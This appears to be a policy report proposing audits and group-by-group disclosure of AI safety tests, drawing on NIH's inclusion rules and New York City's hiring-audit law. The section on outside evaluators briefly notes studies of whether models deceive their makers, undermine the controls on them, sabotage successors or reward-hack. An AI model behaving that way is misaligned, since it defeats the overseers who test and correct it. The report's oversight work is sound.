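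GAO did not look for patients harmed by the gaps, so this audit, like the one in 1990, is evidence about paperwork. It still exposes a weakness in the model clause. Under paragraph 6, fines start 30 days after the attorney general notifies a developer that results are missing, so they depend on someone in that office noticing. The FDA began testing a worksheet for counting trial participants, and a standard review form with a heading for sex differences, more than two years after its rule took effect. A state should have its checklist ready by the day the clause takes effect.

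### Why developers should run the tests anyway

AI developers should keep running the tests themselves, as drug companies do under the FDA.

Developers can run tests that nobody else can, because they have their users' conversations. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, to an unreleased model. According to OpenAI, this improved its estimates of how often models would misbehave after launch, and the models were less likely to recognize that they were being tested. A developer could do the same with conversations from accounts it already treats as belonging to teenagers, while an outside tester would have to make up such conversations.

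Outside assessments are also slow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study one question, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in about the same time. A developer can test each candidate version during development and fix problems before they reach users.

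The developer's knowledge of its product also matters in testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman's remark that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was talking about AI agents, but her point applies equally to a chatbot for teenagers. The people who built the chatbot's age checks and parental alerts know which of them a test has to switch on.

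Developers sometimes publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic, for example, reported that its models' answers about suicide had gotten worse. The question is how to let developers do most of the testing while making it hard for them to bias the results.

### Shaping a result without falsifying it

A developer has six opportunities to make a group's result look better without reporting a false number. The table gives an example of each and the safeguard that fits it best.

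| Choice | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Test 16- and 17-year-olds and call them "teenagers" | A plan, filed in advance, that defines each group |
| Prompts | Use questions like those the model met in training | Held-out tests, which the developer has never seen |
| Grader | Count only explicit instructions for self-harm as unsafe | Raw transcripts that someone else can grade again |
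| Model version | Test with more safeguards switched on than customers get | An outside rerun on the product as sold |
| Merged categories | Average younger and older teenagers together | A plan that fixes the age bands, with counts for each |
| Omission | Run several tests and publish the best one | A plan that lists every test, and transcripts of every run |

Merging age bands hides a gap just as an overall average does. If a model gives unsafe replies in 8% of 500 cases with users aged 13 to 15 and in 2% of 1,500 cases with users aged 16 and 17, the developer can truthfully report a rate of 3.5% for teenagers.

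A developer can lower its reported rate of unsafe responses by leaving out some test results, even if it doesn't change the model between tests. If the model's true rate is 4%, a test of 500 cases will produce about 20 unsafe responses, give or take four or five. A developer that ran five such tests, with new prompts each time, could expect the lowest count to be about 15, or 3%. If it published only that result, its reported rate would be a quarter lower than the true rate.

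#### Evidence from existing safety reports

The best-documented recent case of selective reporting concerns the speed of AI research, not user groups. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible.

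The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate but left out the doubt. The doubt mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit, since METR could see the difference only because Anthropic had shared the private version.

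Other evidence shows how much discretion a tester has. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Honest outsiders have the same discretion: when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on METR's scoring choices. METR disclosed this in a post that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve.

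OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. It said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which ones to report.

None of this shows a developer hiding a bad result for a particular user group. If one had, outsiders would struggle to find out, because developers publish few results by group for them to compare.

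#### Where the safeguards fall short

A plan filed in advance is weaker protection for AI than for drugs. An AI developer can put 2,000 prompts to its model in an evening, study the answers and file its plan the next morning, whereas a drug sponsor can't secretly run a trial on 3,000 patients before telling the FDA about it.

Held-out tests make up for some of this, because a developer can't prepare for prompts it has never seen. But each batch works properly only once, since the prompts have to pass through the developer's computers to reach the model, and the developer could then train on them. Outside testers therefore need fresh prompts for each new model, and could publish the used ones.

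With the raw transcripts, someone else could regrade the replies and catch grading that was too lenient. When the users are invented, the transcripts don't reveal anyone's private information. Some will still contain dangerous replies about self-harm, so developers should give the transcripts to an auditor rather than post them online.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. This is reasonable because a quick fix protects users, but a developer could fix little more than its model's replies to the auditor's prompts. The auditor should therefore publish the rate from before the fix, then measure the improvement with new prompts.

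### An invented rerun

Of these safeguards, only a rerun by an outside auditor checks the published number directly. Suppose a developer reports 20 unsafe replies in 2,000 self-harm test cases with users under 18, or 1%. The auditor writes 500 new prompts on the same subject, runs them on the same model and finds 15 unsafe replies, or 3%.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor first assumes that both tests measured the same underlying rate. Together they found 35 unsafe replies in 2,500 cases, or 1.4%. If that were the true rate, the typical chance difference between two tests of these sizes (the standard error) would be

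√[0.014 × 0.986 × (1/2,000 + 1/500)] ≈ 0.0059,

or about 0.59 percentage points. The observed gap is two points, so

z = 0.02 ÷ 0.0059 ≈ 3.4.

A gap at least 3.4 standard errors wide, in either direction, would arise by chance about once in 1,500 pairs of tests. That figure comes from an approximation that is less accurate with so few unsafe replies. An exact calculation gives roughly once in 500, which is still unlikely. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points.

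#### What the gap could mean

It would be unfair to accuse the developer of anything yet, because the auditor's prompts may be harder, and several other differences could have the same effect.

The next step is to rerun some of the developer's own prompts. Suppose the auditor picks 500 of the original 2,000 at random and finds five unsafe replies, or 1%. That supports the developer's figure, and the new prompts are the likely cause of the gap. If the auditor finds 15 again, the new prompts aren't the cause. The two sides may have tested different versions of the model, switched on different safeguards or graded differently. Having each side grade the other's transcripts would show whether their grading differs.

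The auditor's use of harder prompts doesn't fully excuse the developer. If real teenagers write more like the auditor than like the developer, the auditor's figure of 3% is the better guide to what they will experience. The developer's records of ordinary use could help show whose prompts are more realistic.

The auditor should also test the new prompts on the model with adult users. If 14 of the 500 replies to adults are unsafe (2.8%), the prompts are hard for both groups and there is little sign that teenagers are worse off. If only five are unsafe (1%), the auditor has found a gap between the groups that the developer's own test may have missed.

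#### How strict the auditor should be

The model clause's first schedule lists 13 combinations of hazard and user group. If an auditor reran all 13 and questioned any result that differed at the usual 5% level, an honest developer would still have a 49% chance of having at least one result questioned (1 − 0.95¹³). Requiring a z of at least 3 would cut that chance to about 3.5%, and the gap in the example would still meet that threshold.

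The result would not count if the developer had overstated its sample size. Suppose the 2,000 cases were 200 prompts run ten times each, with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier. They would carry about as much information as 364 independent cases, and z would fall to about 2.5. An auditor therefore needs to know the number of separate prompts before doing the calculation.

A rerun of 500 cases is also too small to catch a modest understatement. If it had found ten unsafe replies instead of 15, that would still be twice the developer's rate, but z would be only 1.8. Passing such a check therefore means only that the published rate is probably not wildly wrong.

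### What outside evaluators can see now

Outside access to the leading developers improved quickly in autumn 2026. It has mostly gone to people studying whether models might deceive their makers or escape control.

#### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

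These terms are much better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days later but arranged under the older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have blocked publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

Developers can still redact important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

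#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of their separate assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. METR also expects to test the systems that monitor the models. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

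According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

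Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it properly). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

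Transluce says this is not the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

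#### The EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by making outside testing the default. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models for large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Manipulation is one of those risks, so an evaluator could test whether a model manipulates teenagers more easily than adults, but the code does not require that comparison.

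#### User groups are missing

None of OpenAI's assignments to its four assessors covers safety by user group, and neither does METR's work at Anthropic on the speed of research. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, lists child safety among its research interests and could do such work if it and OpenAI agreed to widen its assignment.

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most relevant outside test so far, a check of ChatGPT for Teens, using ordinary accounts and no special access.

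### What a user-group rerun would need

Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough, because some of the worst failures can happen earlier, inside the company. The argument is convincing for a model that might sabotage its successor, but it matters much less for bad diet advice, which can hurt a teenager only through a product the teenager can use.

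A user-group rerun therefore needs far less access than METR has at Anthropic. The auditor needs the developer's prompts, transcripts and grading instructions, the model version the developer tested, and a way to set the user's age and the safeguards. Internal messages and training records aren't necessary.

Ordinary accounts are a useful cross-check on an auditor's official connection, but they cannot fully replace it because they give access only to the current version of the model, which may not be the tested one. If the model behaves better through the official connection than through an account anyone could open, the developer should explain the difference.

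The model clause could gain an eighth paragraph:

8. Before it tests a model under this section, a developer shall file a plan with the attorney general that names the user groups, the categories, the source and number of prompts, the grader and the model version. It shall keep every transcript, and a working copy of the tested version, for one year. An evaluator chosen by the attorney general may read the prompts and transcripts, rerun any test with the same or new prompts, and publish the rates without the developer's consent.

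This is consistent with paragraph 5, which lets developers withhold their prompts from the public but not from an auditor. The right to publish rates without consent is easier to justify here than at METR, where the disputed material could help a rival build a stronger model.

The attorney general chooses the evaluator because developers would have a reason to choose a lenient one. Illinois's new audit law has developers hire their own auditors. A state could use these auditors to check that the plan and transcripts exist, and appoint someone else to rerun the tests.

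Independent checking also needs funding. An evaluator would grade 8,500 replies, from 500 cases for each of the schedule's 13 combinations and 500 for a comparison group on each of its four hazards. At the earlier rate of five minutes a reply and $100 an hour, that comes to about $71,000 per model, before the cost of writing prompts. To protect their independence, Transluce and METR have declined payment from the companies they assess, but non-profits can't cover that cost for every model on the market. If all the developers covered by the law paid a fee to the state, none would pay its own examiner directly. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

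## Measuring compliance once the rule is in force

Under the model clause, the attorney general would count each year how many results developers published on time, late or not at all. NIH's experience suggests that this count is too simple. NIH has had three duties to track: including women, comparing the sexes and, since the 2016 amendments, publishing the comparison. Within a few years it had figures on including women, and they looked good, but more than 20 years after the Act it had none on comparing the sexes.

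### Counting women

In 1995, NIH set up a central system for counting study participants. GAO's 2000 audit used the figures for fiscal year 1997, when women made up 61.9% of participants in research NIH funded at outside institutions. That total includes studies open only to women, such as those on reproductive health. Excluding single-sex studies, the share was 52.1%, which is a better measure of whether studies open to both sexes included women.

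The figures were rough because nobody verified the numbers that scientists sent in, and NIH staff disagreed about which studies to count. The average was 52%, but the share of women varied widely between studies. Women made up at least 40% of participants in 70% of the 5,089 studies whose participants' sex was known, and less than 30% in 940 studies (18%).

GAO repeated the audit in 2015. Women made up 57% of participants in NIH-funded clinical research in fiscal year 2014, and GAO found that they had outnumbered men every year since 2005. The audit's institute-by-institute figures for phase III trials are much less reassuring.

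| Women as a share of phase III participants | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIH | 62.1% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Cancer institute | 62.1% | 81.1% | 61.7% |
| Heart, lung and blood institute | 41.0% | 42.7% | 44.9% |
| Neurological disorders and stroke institute | 40.0% | 39.4% | 43.5% |

The high overall share of women in 2013, shown in the first row, was probably due to a few large cancer trials and not to a general improvement. The cancer institute's share rose and fell with the total, while the share in heart, lung and blood trials hardly changed.

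An institute's total can also hide a gap. In 2013, women made up 57.5% of participants in all of the heart institute's clinical research but only 42.7% in its phase III trials.

It isn't clear whether 42.7% is too low. NIH holds that the right number of women depends on the scientific question and on how common the disease is among them, so a fair share could be above or below half. Judging the figure would require knowing which diseases the trials covered, and NIH did not routinely sort its enrolment data by disease. In April 2015, members of its women's health advisory committee, who didn't have the institutes' figures, complained that published heart trials seemed to include fewer women than NIH's totals implied. To get all the institutes' figures, a member of the public would have had to follow up to 25 separate council meetings or ask for the records.

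GAO recommended that NIH publish the institutes' figures and look for a way to break enrolment down by disease. According to an NIH timeline, the agency first reported inclusion statistics by disease category in 2019, 26 years after the Act.

Kaplan, Song and colleagues (2025) counted trials instead of people in *Sex Distribution of Clinical Trial Participants*. They covered all 27,218 phase III trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, from 2000 to the start of 2024, regardless of funding source. Of the 24,659 trials on conditions not specific to one sex, 95.3% included both women and men, 3.4% included only women, and 1.2% included only men.

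Counting the trials that include both sexes prevents one huge study from distorting the result, but it sets a very low standard. A trial with one woman and 999 men would count, because Kaplan and colleagues could not determine the proportions. They also note that women remain underrepresented in heart disease trials.

### Looking for the analysis

NIH built nothing similar for analysis. In 2000, GAO found little evidence in grant files that anyone was applying the requirement to design trials to compare the sexes. NIH responded with specific guidance for applicants and reviewers, and amended its policy in October 2001.

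Fourteen years later, GAO could not tell whether the guidance had worked. The NIH staff who supervise grants had a checklist to record whether a study was enrolling the women it had promised. The checklist didn't ask whether the study would compare women with men, and NIH's database had no field for it. Researchers described their plans in the text of each application, so NIH couldn't easily count how many studies planned the comparison.

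NIH officials told GAO that they relied on reviewers and staff to check each trial and weren't sure a summary would be useful, but they agreed to add a question to the checklist for grants from fiscal year 2016. Patricia Schroeder, who had introduced the original bills in the House, criticized NIH in KFF Health News' *NIH Isn't Ensuring That Clinical Trials Account For Different Outcomes By Sex*. She compared the agency to a child who moves wet laundry to the dryer but doesn't switch it on because nobody said to.

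Without NIH figures, outsiders had to search medical journals for evidence of compliance. *Women subjects in NIH-funded clinical research literature* (Vidaver and colleagues, 2000) covered four leading journals in selected years from 1993 to 1998. Among NIH-funded studies that included women and weren't about a sex-specific condition, between a quarter and a third analysed the data by sex. The share did not change significantly over the period.

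A second team surveyed randomised trials published in 2004, 2009 and 2015. Its latest report is *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Geller, Koch and colleagues, 2018). *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials* (2011) covers the 2009 trials.

| Year of publication | Trials that enrolled both sexes | Typical share of women | Trials that reported an outcome by sex |
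|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 46 | 37% (mean) | 13% |
| 2009 | 56 | 37% (median) | 25% |
| 2015 | 107 | 46% (median) | 26% |

The figures in the last column for 2004 and 2015 also count trials that only adjusted the overall result for the mix of women and men (that is, included sex as a covariate). That adjustment doesn't show whether the treatment worked differently in women, so the share of trials with a useful comparison was lower than these figures.

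According to the original article's abstract, 75% of the 2009 trials reported no outcomes by sex, and 64% had no analysis by race or ethnicity. Some secondary accounts give 64% as the figure for sex, probably because someone copied the wrong number.

Geller and colleagues concluded that NIH's policies had not significantly increased reporting by sex, but the figures are too imprecise to show that nothing changed. The share of trials reporting results by sex doubled between 2004 and 2015, and if the true share had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. The surveys also differed in ways that could hide a trend or create one. The first two covered all federally funded trials in nine journals, while the third covered only NIH-funded trials in 14 journals. The surveys do show that about three-quarters of these trials still did not report women's results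 separately 22 years after the Act.

Many of those trials may not have broken any rule, since the analysis requirement has exceptions and researchers did not yet have to publish the comparison. NIH officials told GAO in 2000 that editors often discouraged researchers from reporting that they found no difference. In 2015, editors at one medical journal gave GAO a better reason for omitting a comparison, saying that a trial too small for it could produce a wrong answer.

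A reader of a published article can't tell whether the researchers never compared the sexes, compared them and found no difference, or had the comparison cut by an editor. Some trials are never published in a journal. GAO cites a study showing that journals had published fewer than half of NIH-funded trials within 30 months of completion. A field in NIH's database would have answered most of these questions at little cost.

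### A separate policy on sex in research

The 574 NIH-funded papers mentioned earlier are evidence of compliance with NIH's policy on "sex as a biological variable" rather than with the 1993 Act. The policy covers studies of both people and animals, so it is much broader than the Act's duty to analyse phase III trials. It also requires less, since researchers have to consider sex but don't always have to compare the sexes.

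A team at Northwestern University chose one paper for each of a random sample of standard NIH research grants funded in 2017 and 2018. *Much Progress Needed Planning Research to Consider Sex as a Biological Variable* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that 350 of the papers included both sexes, 290 stated how many subjects were male and female, and 155 analysed the data by sex. Only 24 gave reasons for how the sexes were included or analysed.

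The 155 papers are 44% of those that included both sexes but only 27% of the whole sample. The 27% figure understates compliance, because the sample includes studies for which one sex was appropriate, such as those on prostate cancer. The 44% figure excludes studies that should have included both sexes and didn't.

Northwestern University's *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies break down findings by sex* reports that the share of papers that included both sexes rose from 49% in 2019 to 61%. The earlier figure appears to come from a different sample, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend. The study also found that research on people was much more likely than research on animals to include and analyse both sexes. A combined figure therefore understates how well researchers follow the policy in studies of people.

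Disclosure of subjects' sex varied between institutes under the same policy. According to Eglovitch, almost a quarter of the studies funded by the allergy and infectious diseases institute did not disclose it, while those funded by the institute on aging consistently did.

A paper can claim a sex difference without having tested for one. *XYomics*, an article about software for finding sex differences in molecular data, cites a review in which most of the NIH-funded studies that claimed to examine sex lacked an appropriate statistical test. An auditor who only looked for the word "sex" in the results would have counted those studies as compliant.

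### The duty to post results

The 2016 amendments, part of the 21st Century Cures Act, were meant to solve the publication problem by bypassing journals. Under NIH's *Amendment* to its inclusion policy, researchers submit their comparisons to ClinicalTrials.gov, where journal editors can't cut results they find uninteresting.

NIH's *Inclusion of Women and Minorities as Participants in Research Involving Human Subjects* calls for a comparison between groups on each primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Researchers are also supposed to list these outcomes by group when they first register the trial, so anyone can later check the registry for planned results that were never reported.

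Registering the breakdown in advance matters because the registry collects results on the outcomes that researchers have named. In 2015 NIH was planning a general rule that all its trials should post results, and officials told GAO that the rule would reveal sex differences only where a trial had named them as an outcome. A researcher who had not named a comparison by sex could have complied by posting a single average for men and women together.

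Under the U.S. Code, the NIH director must encourage reporting by other means for trials outside the posting requirement, mostly those that don't test FDA-regulated products.

None of the journal surveys can show whether researchers obey the posting duty, because the latest covers trials published in 2015. The Northwestern sample is recent enough but measures compliance with the policy on sex as a biological variable. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* comes closer. It found that most of 363 NIH-funded trials in children reported participants' race and ethnicity, both in journals and on ClinicalTrials.gov. That is a good result for the first duty, but it shows only who took part.

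A proper test would start with every phase III trial subject to the duty and funded by NIH since December 2017. It would count how many have finished, how many of those have posted results, and how many of the posted results compare the sexes on every primary outcome. Part of this count should come from the compliance reports of NIH's advisory councils. Large trials take years, so many of those funded in 2018 would have finished only recently.

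### Whether women's exclusion was overstated

Kaplan and colleagues present their 95.3% figure as evidence against the idea that trials commonly exclude women. In 1994, the Institute of Medicine's committee had already found too little evidence of a general pattern of exclusion. If women were never widely excluded, the 1993 Act solved a smaller problem than its supporters believed.

Using Kaplan's figures this way is a problem because the data begin in 2000, while the article that Kaplan and colleagues cite for the idea of common exclusion appeared in 1994. The Act's supporters would hope to see a high rate of inclusion after it passed. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors still prescribe many drugs approved on the basis of older trials with a disproportionate number of men, so past exclusion can affect a patient today even if it has stopped.

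The critics are right that very few large trials now exclude women without an obvious reason, and campaigners who suggest otherwise are out of date. For the period before 1993, the evidence supports a narrower complaint about heart disease and AIDS. Neither point shows whether a particular drug works as well in women as in men, which is what a woman's doctor wants to know.

### What the law can take credit for

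Nobody can measure the Act's effect on enrolment directly. The Act applied to all NIH-funded clinical research at once, which left no comparison group, and NIH began its central count two years after the Act passed.

Vidaver and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a baseline. About four-fifths of the NIH-funded studies published in 1993 on conditions that weren't sex-specific already included women, and the Act can't have influenced them. The share was much the same in 1998, but trials take years and most of the studies published by then had probably won their funding under older rules, so this doesn't prove the Act failed. Still, the high figures of later decades started from a level that was already high before the Act could have had any effect.

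Part of the rise in women's numbers also came from studies designed for women. In 1991 NIH launched the Women's Health Initiative, a study of the main causes of death and disability after menopause. By the end of 1998 it had enrolled more than 68,000 women in its clinical trials and was due to follow about 100,000 more without treating them. The Initiative probably explains much of why women made up 74.8% of NIH's phase III participants in 1997. NIH started it in response to the criticism of 1990, so the campaign for women's health deserves credit for it, but the 1993 Act does not because it came later.

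Trials that the Act doesn't cover offer a rough comparison. ClinicalTrials.gov listed NIH as the funder of only 1,314 of the 23,304 trials added in 2014, so Kaplan's 95.3% mostly describes trials outside the Act. Women were 52% of participants in the drug company trials that GAO audited in 2001, although no rule made those companies enrol them. For 2015, *Reporting of Participant Race, Sex, and Socioeconomic Status in Randomized Clinical Trials* reports a median of 44% women in trials in general medical journals, compared with 46% in the NIH-funded trials in Geller's survey. The two surveys used different journals and rules, so the two-point gap means little.

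These similarities suggest that enrolment would have risen a good deal without the Act, but they don't rule out an indirect effect. Once NIH expected women in its trials, university scientists who also ran trials for drug companies may have started including women in those too.

Comparisons between countries, by contrast, offer some support for a mandate. *Redesigning medicine*, a review of how sex and gender affect health care, cites a study in which countries with stronger rules and dedicated funding produced more high-quality research on the subject. Where the rules were weaker, journals' own policies partly compensated. But a country whose scientists already care about sex differences is also more likely to pass a mandate, so the mandate itself may not explain the result.

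The Act had a much clearer effect on NIH's own procedures, which GAO had criticised in 1990. By 2000 NIH had trained more than 1,000 staff, most of the review summaries GAO read mentioned women's participation, and NIH's own laboratories followed the same rule as everyone else. Some of this began under the 1990 policy, but the Act required it and led to records that GAO could check.

On this evidence, the Act probably did more to keep women in trials than to bring them in. Its analysis requirement had little visible effect on what doctors could read, at least until Congress required researchers to post the results.

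### Records for an AI regulator

A state could avoid most of these uncertainties by deciding what to record before its rule takes effect. It would need a data field for each duty, a baseline, and repeated audits.

#### A field for each duty

The model clause already requires developers to publish everything in the right-hand column below except the saved copy. The regulator's job is to enter each item separately for every model, hazard and user group in the schedule.

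| Duty | What NIH recorded | What an AI regulator should record |
|---|---|---|
| Include the group | Participants by sex, centrally from 1995 | The number of independent test cases |
| Compare it with others | No summary figures as of 2015 | The gap and its 95% interval, or the published reason for leaving the group out |
| Publish the result | Analyses posted on a registry, for grants awarded from December 2017 | The date of publication, with a saved copy |

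Suppose 100 results are due in the rule's first year. Developers test the user group in 95 cases, compare it with another group in 60 and publish the comparison in 40. An official could announce 95% compliance even though a parent looking for the comparison would find it less than half the time. Paragraph 7 of the clause should therefore require the attorney general to report all three numbers, each as a share of the results due. Setting the denominator in the law would also prevent the kind of confusion between the 44% and 27% figures in the Northwestern study.

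The annual report should list each developer's figures as well as the total. If one company releases 20 versions of its model and reports on all of them, the total could look high even if several other companies report nothing. Large cancer trials hid the lower figures for heart disease in the same way.

#### A baseline

The clause takes effect on 1 January 2028, so the regulator should use the sheet described earlier to code the system cards that developers publish during 2027. That would show how much developers disclosed before they had to.

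The regulator also needs a comparison, because disclosure might have improved anyway. Hazards outside the schedule are a better comparison than a neighbouring state without the rule, since the same models and system cards reach both states. Suppose that in 2027 two of ten main models have published results comparing teenagers with adults on self-harm, and two have them on legal advice, which the schedule doesn't cover. By 2029, nine have them on self-harm and four on legal advice. Reporting on self-harm has risen by seven models. If it would have risen by two without the rule, as it did for legal advice, the rule accounts for about five of the seven.

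That estimate could be too low. A company that has built simulated teenagers for its self-harm test can reuse them to test legal advice with little extra work, so the rule might have caused some of the increase there too. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only ten models. It would still be better evidence of cause than anyone has for the 1993 Act.

A baseline for safety is harder to recover later than one for disclosure, because once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test it. Before the rule starts, an independent evaluator should therefore measure how often the leading models give unsafe replies to teenagers and adults. To have fresh prompts each year, it could write several thousand at the start, divide them at random into yearly batches and keep the later batches secret. The batches would be about equally difficult, so a change in the rate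 of unsafe replies would probably reflect a change in the models. The evaluator should also have the current grader mark a sample of the old replies, in case grading standards have shifted.

Batches of 1,140 cases for teenagers, the number calculated earlier, would usually detect a fall from 4% to 2% in the rate of unsafe responses to them. Even a clear fall wouldn't prove that the rule caused it, since models may improve for other reasons. But if reporting became universal and the gap in unsafe-response rates between teenagers and adults stayed the same for years, the legislature would know that disclosure alone was not enough to close it.

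#### A repeat audit

GAO's three audits of NIH came out in 1990, 2000 and 2015. The third was valuable mainly because GAO rechecked a weakness it had reported in the second and found that NIH still couldn't measure compliance with the analysis duty. A gap of 15 years would be far too long for AI. A state auditor should check the attorney general's records every year at first, using the same definitions each time.

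Data from a single year can give a misleading picture of compliance. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers research on AI for eye disease, including 90 studies with NIH funding. Only 48.9% of the 90 reported participants' sex. The share that reported race rose from 11.1% in 2020 to 72.1% in 2021, then fell to 18.2% in 2022 and recovered only to 31.3% in 2023. Some of the swing is chance, because the yearly numbers are small (the percentages imply nine studies in 2020 and 22 in 2022). Even so, an auditor who checked only 2021 would have reported an improvement that was mostly gone the next year.

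The auditor should also read a sample of the published results instead of relying on the attorney general's database. A field marked "compared" could refer to a single sentence, as it could in GAO's audit of drug applications. The auditor should count only results that let a reader work out the size of the gap between user groups.

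## New York City's reporting rule for AI hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires published results by group for software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law deals with discrimination rather than safety, but it shares the model clause's idea that companies must measure how an AI system treats different groups and publish the results, though very few employers have published any.

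### What the law requires

The employer or employment agency that uses a tool is responsible for complying with the rule. Most employers lease these tools from software vendors, which the city often can't regulate because they are based elsewhere. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Although the employer hires the auditor, the auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor.

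The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. These calculations cover the two sexes, seven ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two, so Black women, for example, get their own result.

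Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8, such as 0.75, is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The employer must post the results in the jobs section of its website, with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500.

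### Why safety tests need a different measure

The impact ratio would be a poor measure of AI safety because it depends on whether the auditor counts good outcomes or bad ones. Each ratio in the table is the lower rate divided by the higher one.

| Outcome counted | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for interview | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Rejected | 60% | 70% | 0.86 |
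| Safe replies | 98% | 96% | 0.98 |
| Unsafe replies | 2% | 4% | 0.50 |

The last two rows describe the same model, which fails the second group twice as often as the first. A developer could report a nearly perfect ratio by counting safe replies instead of failures. The gap is two percentage points with either count, which is a good reason for the model clause to require developers to report the gap.

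The city's formula also doesn't account for chance. In the department's example of an audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule doesn't require a margin of error, but it lets the auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That removes some unreliable figures, but the smallest groups may then get no comparison. An AI developer can instead run more test cases for small groups.

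### How many employers published

The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits the way a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

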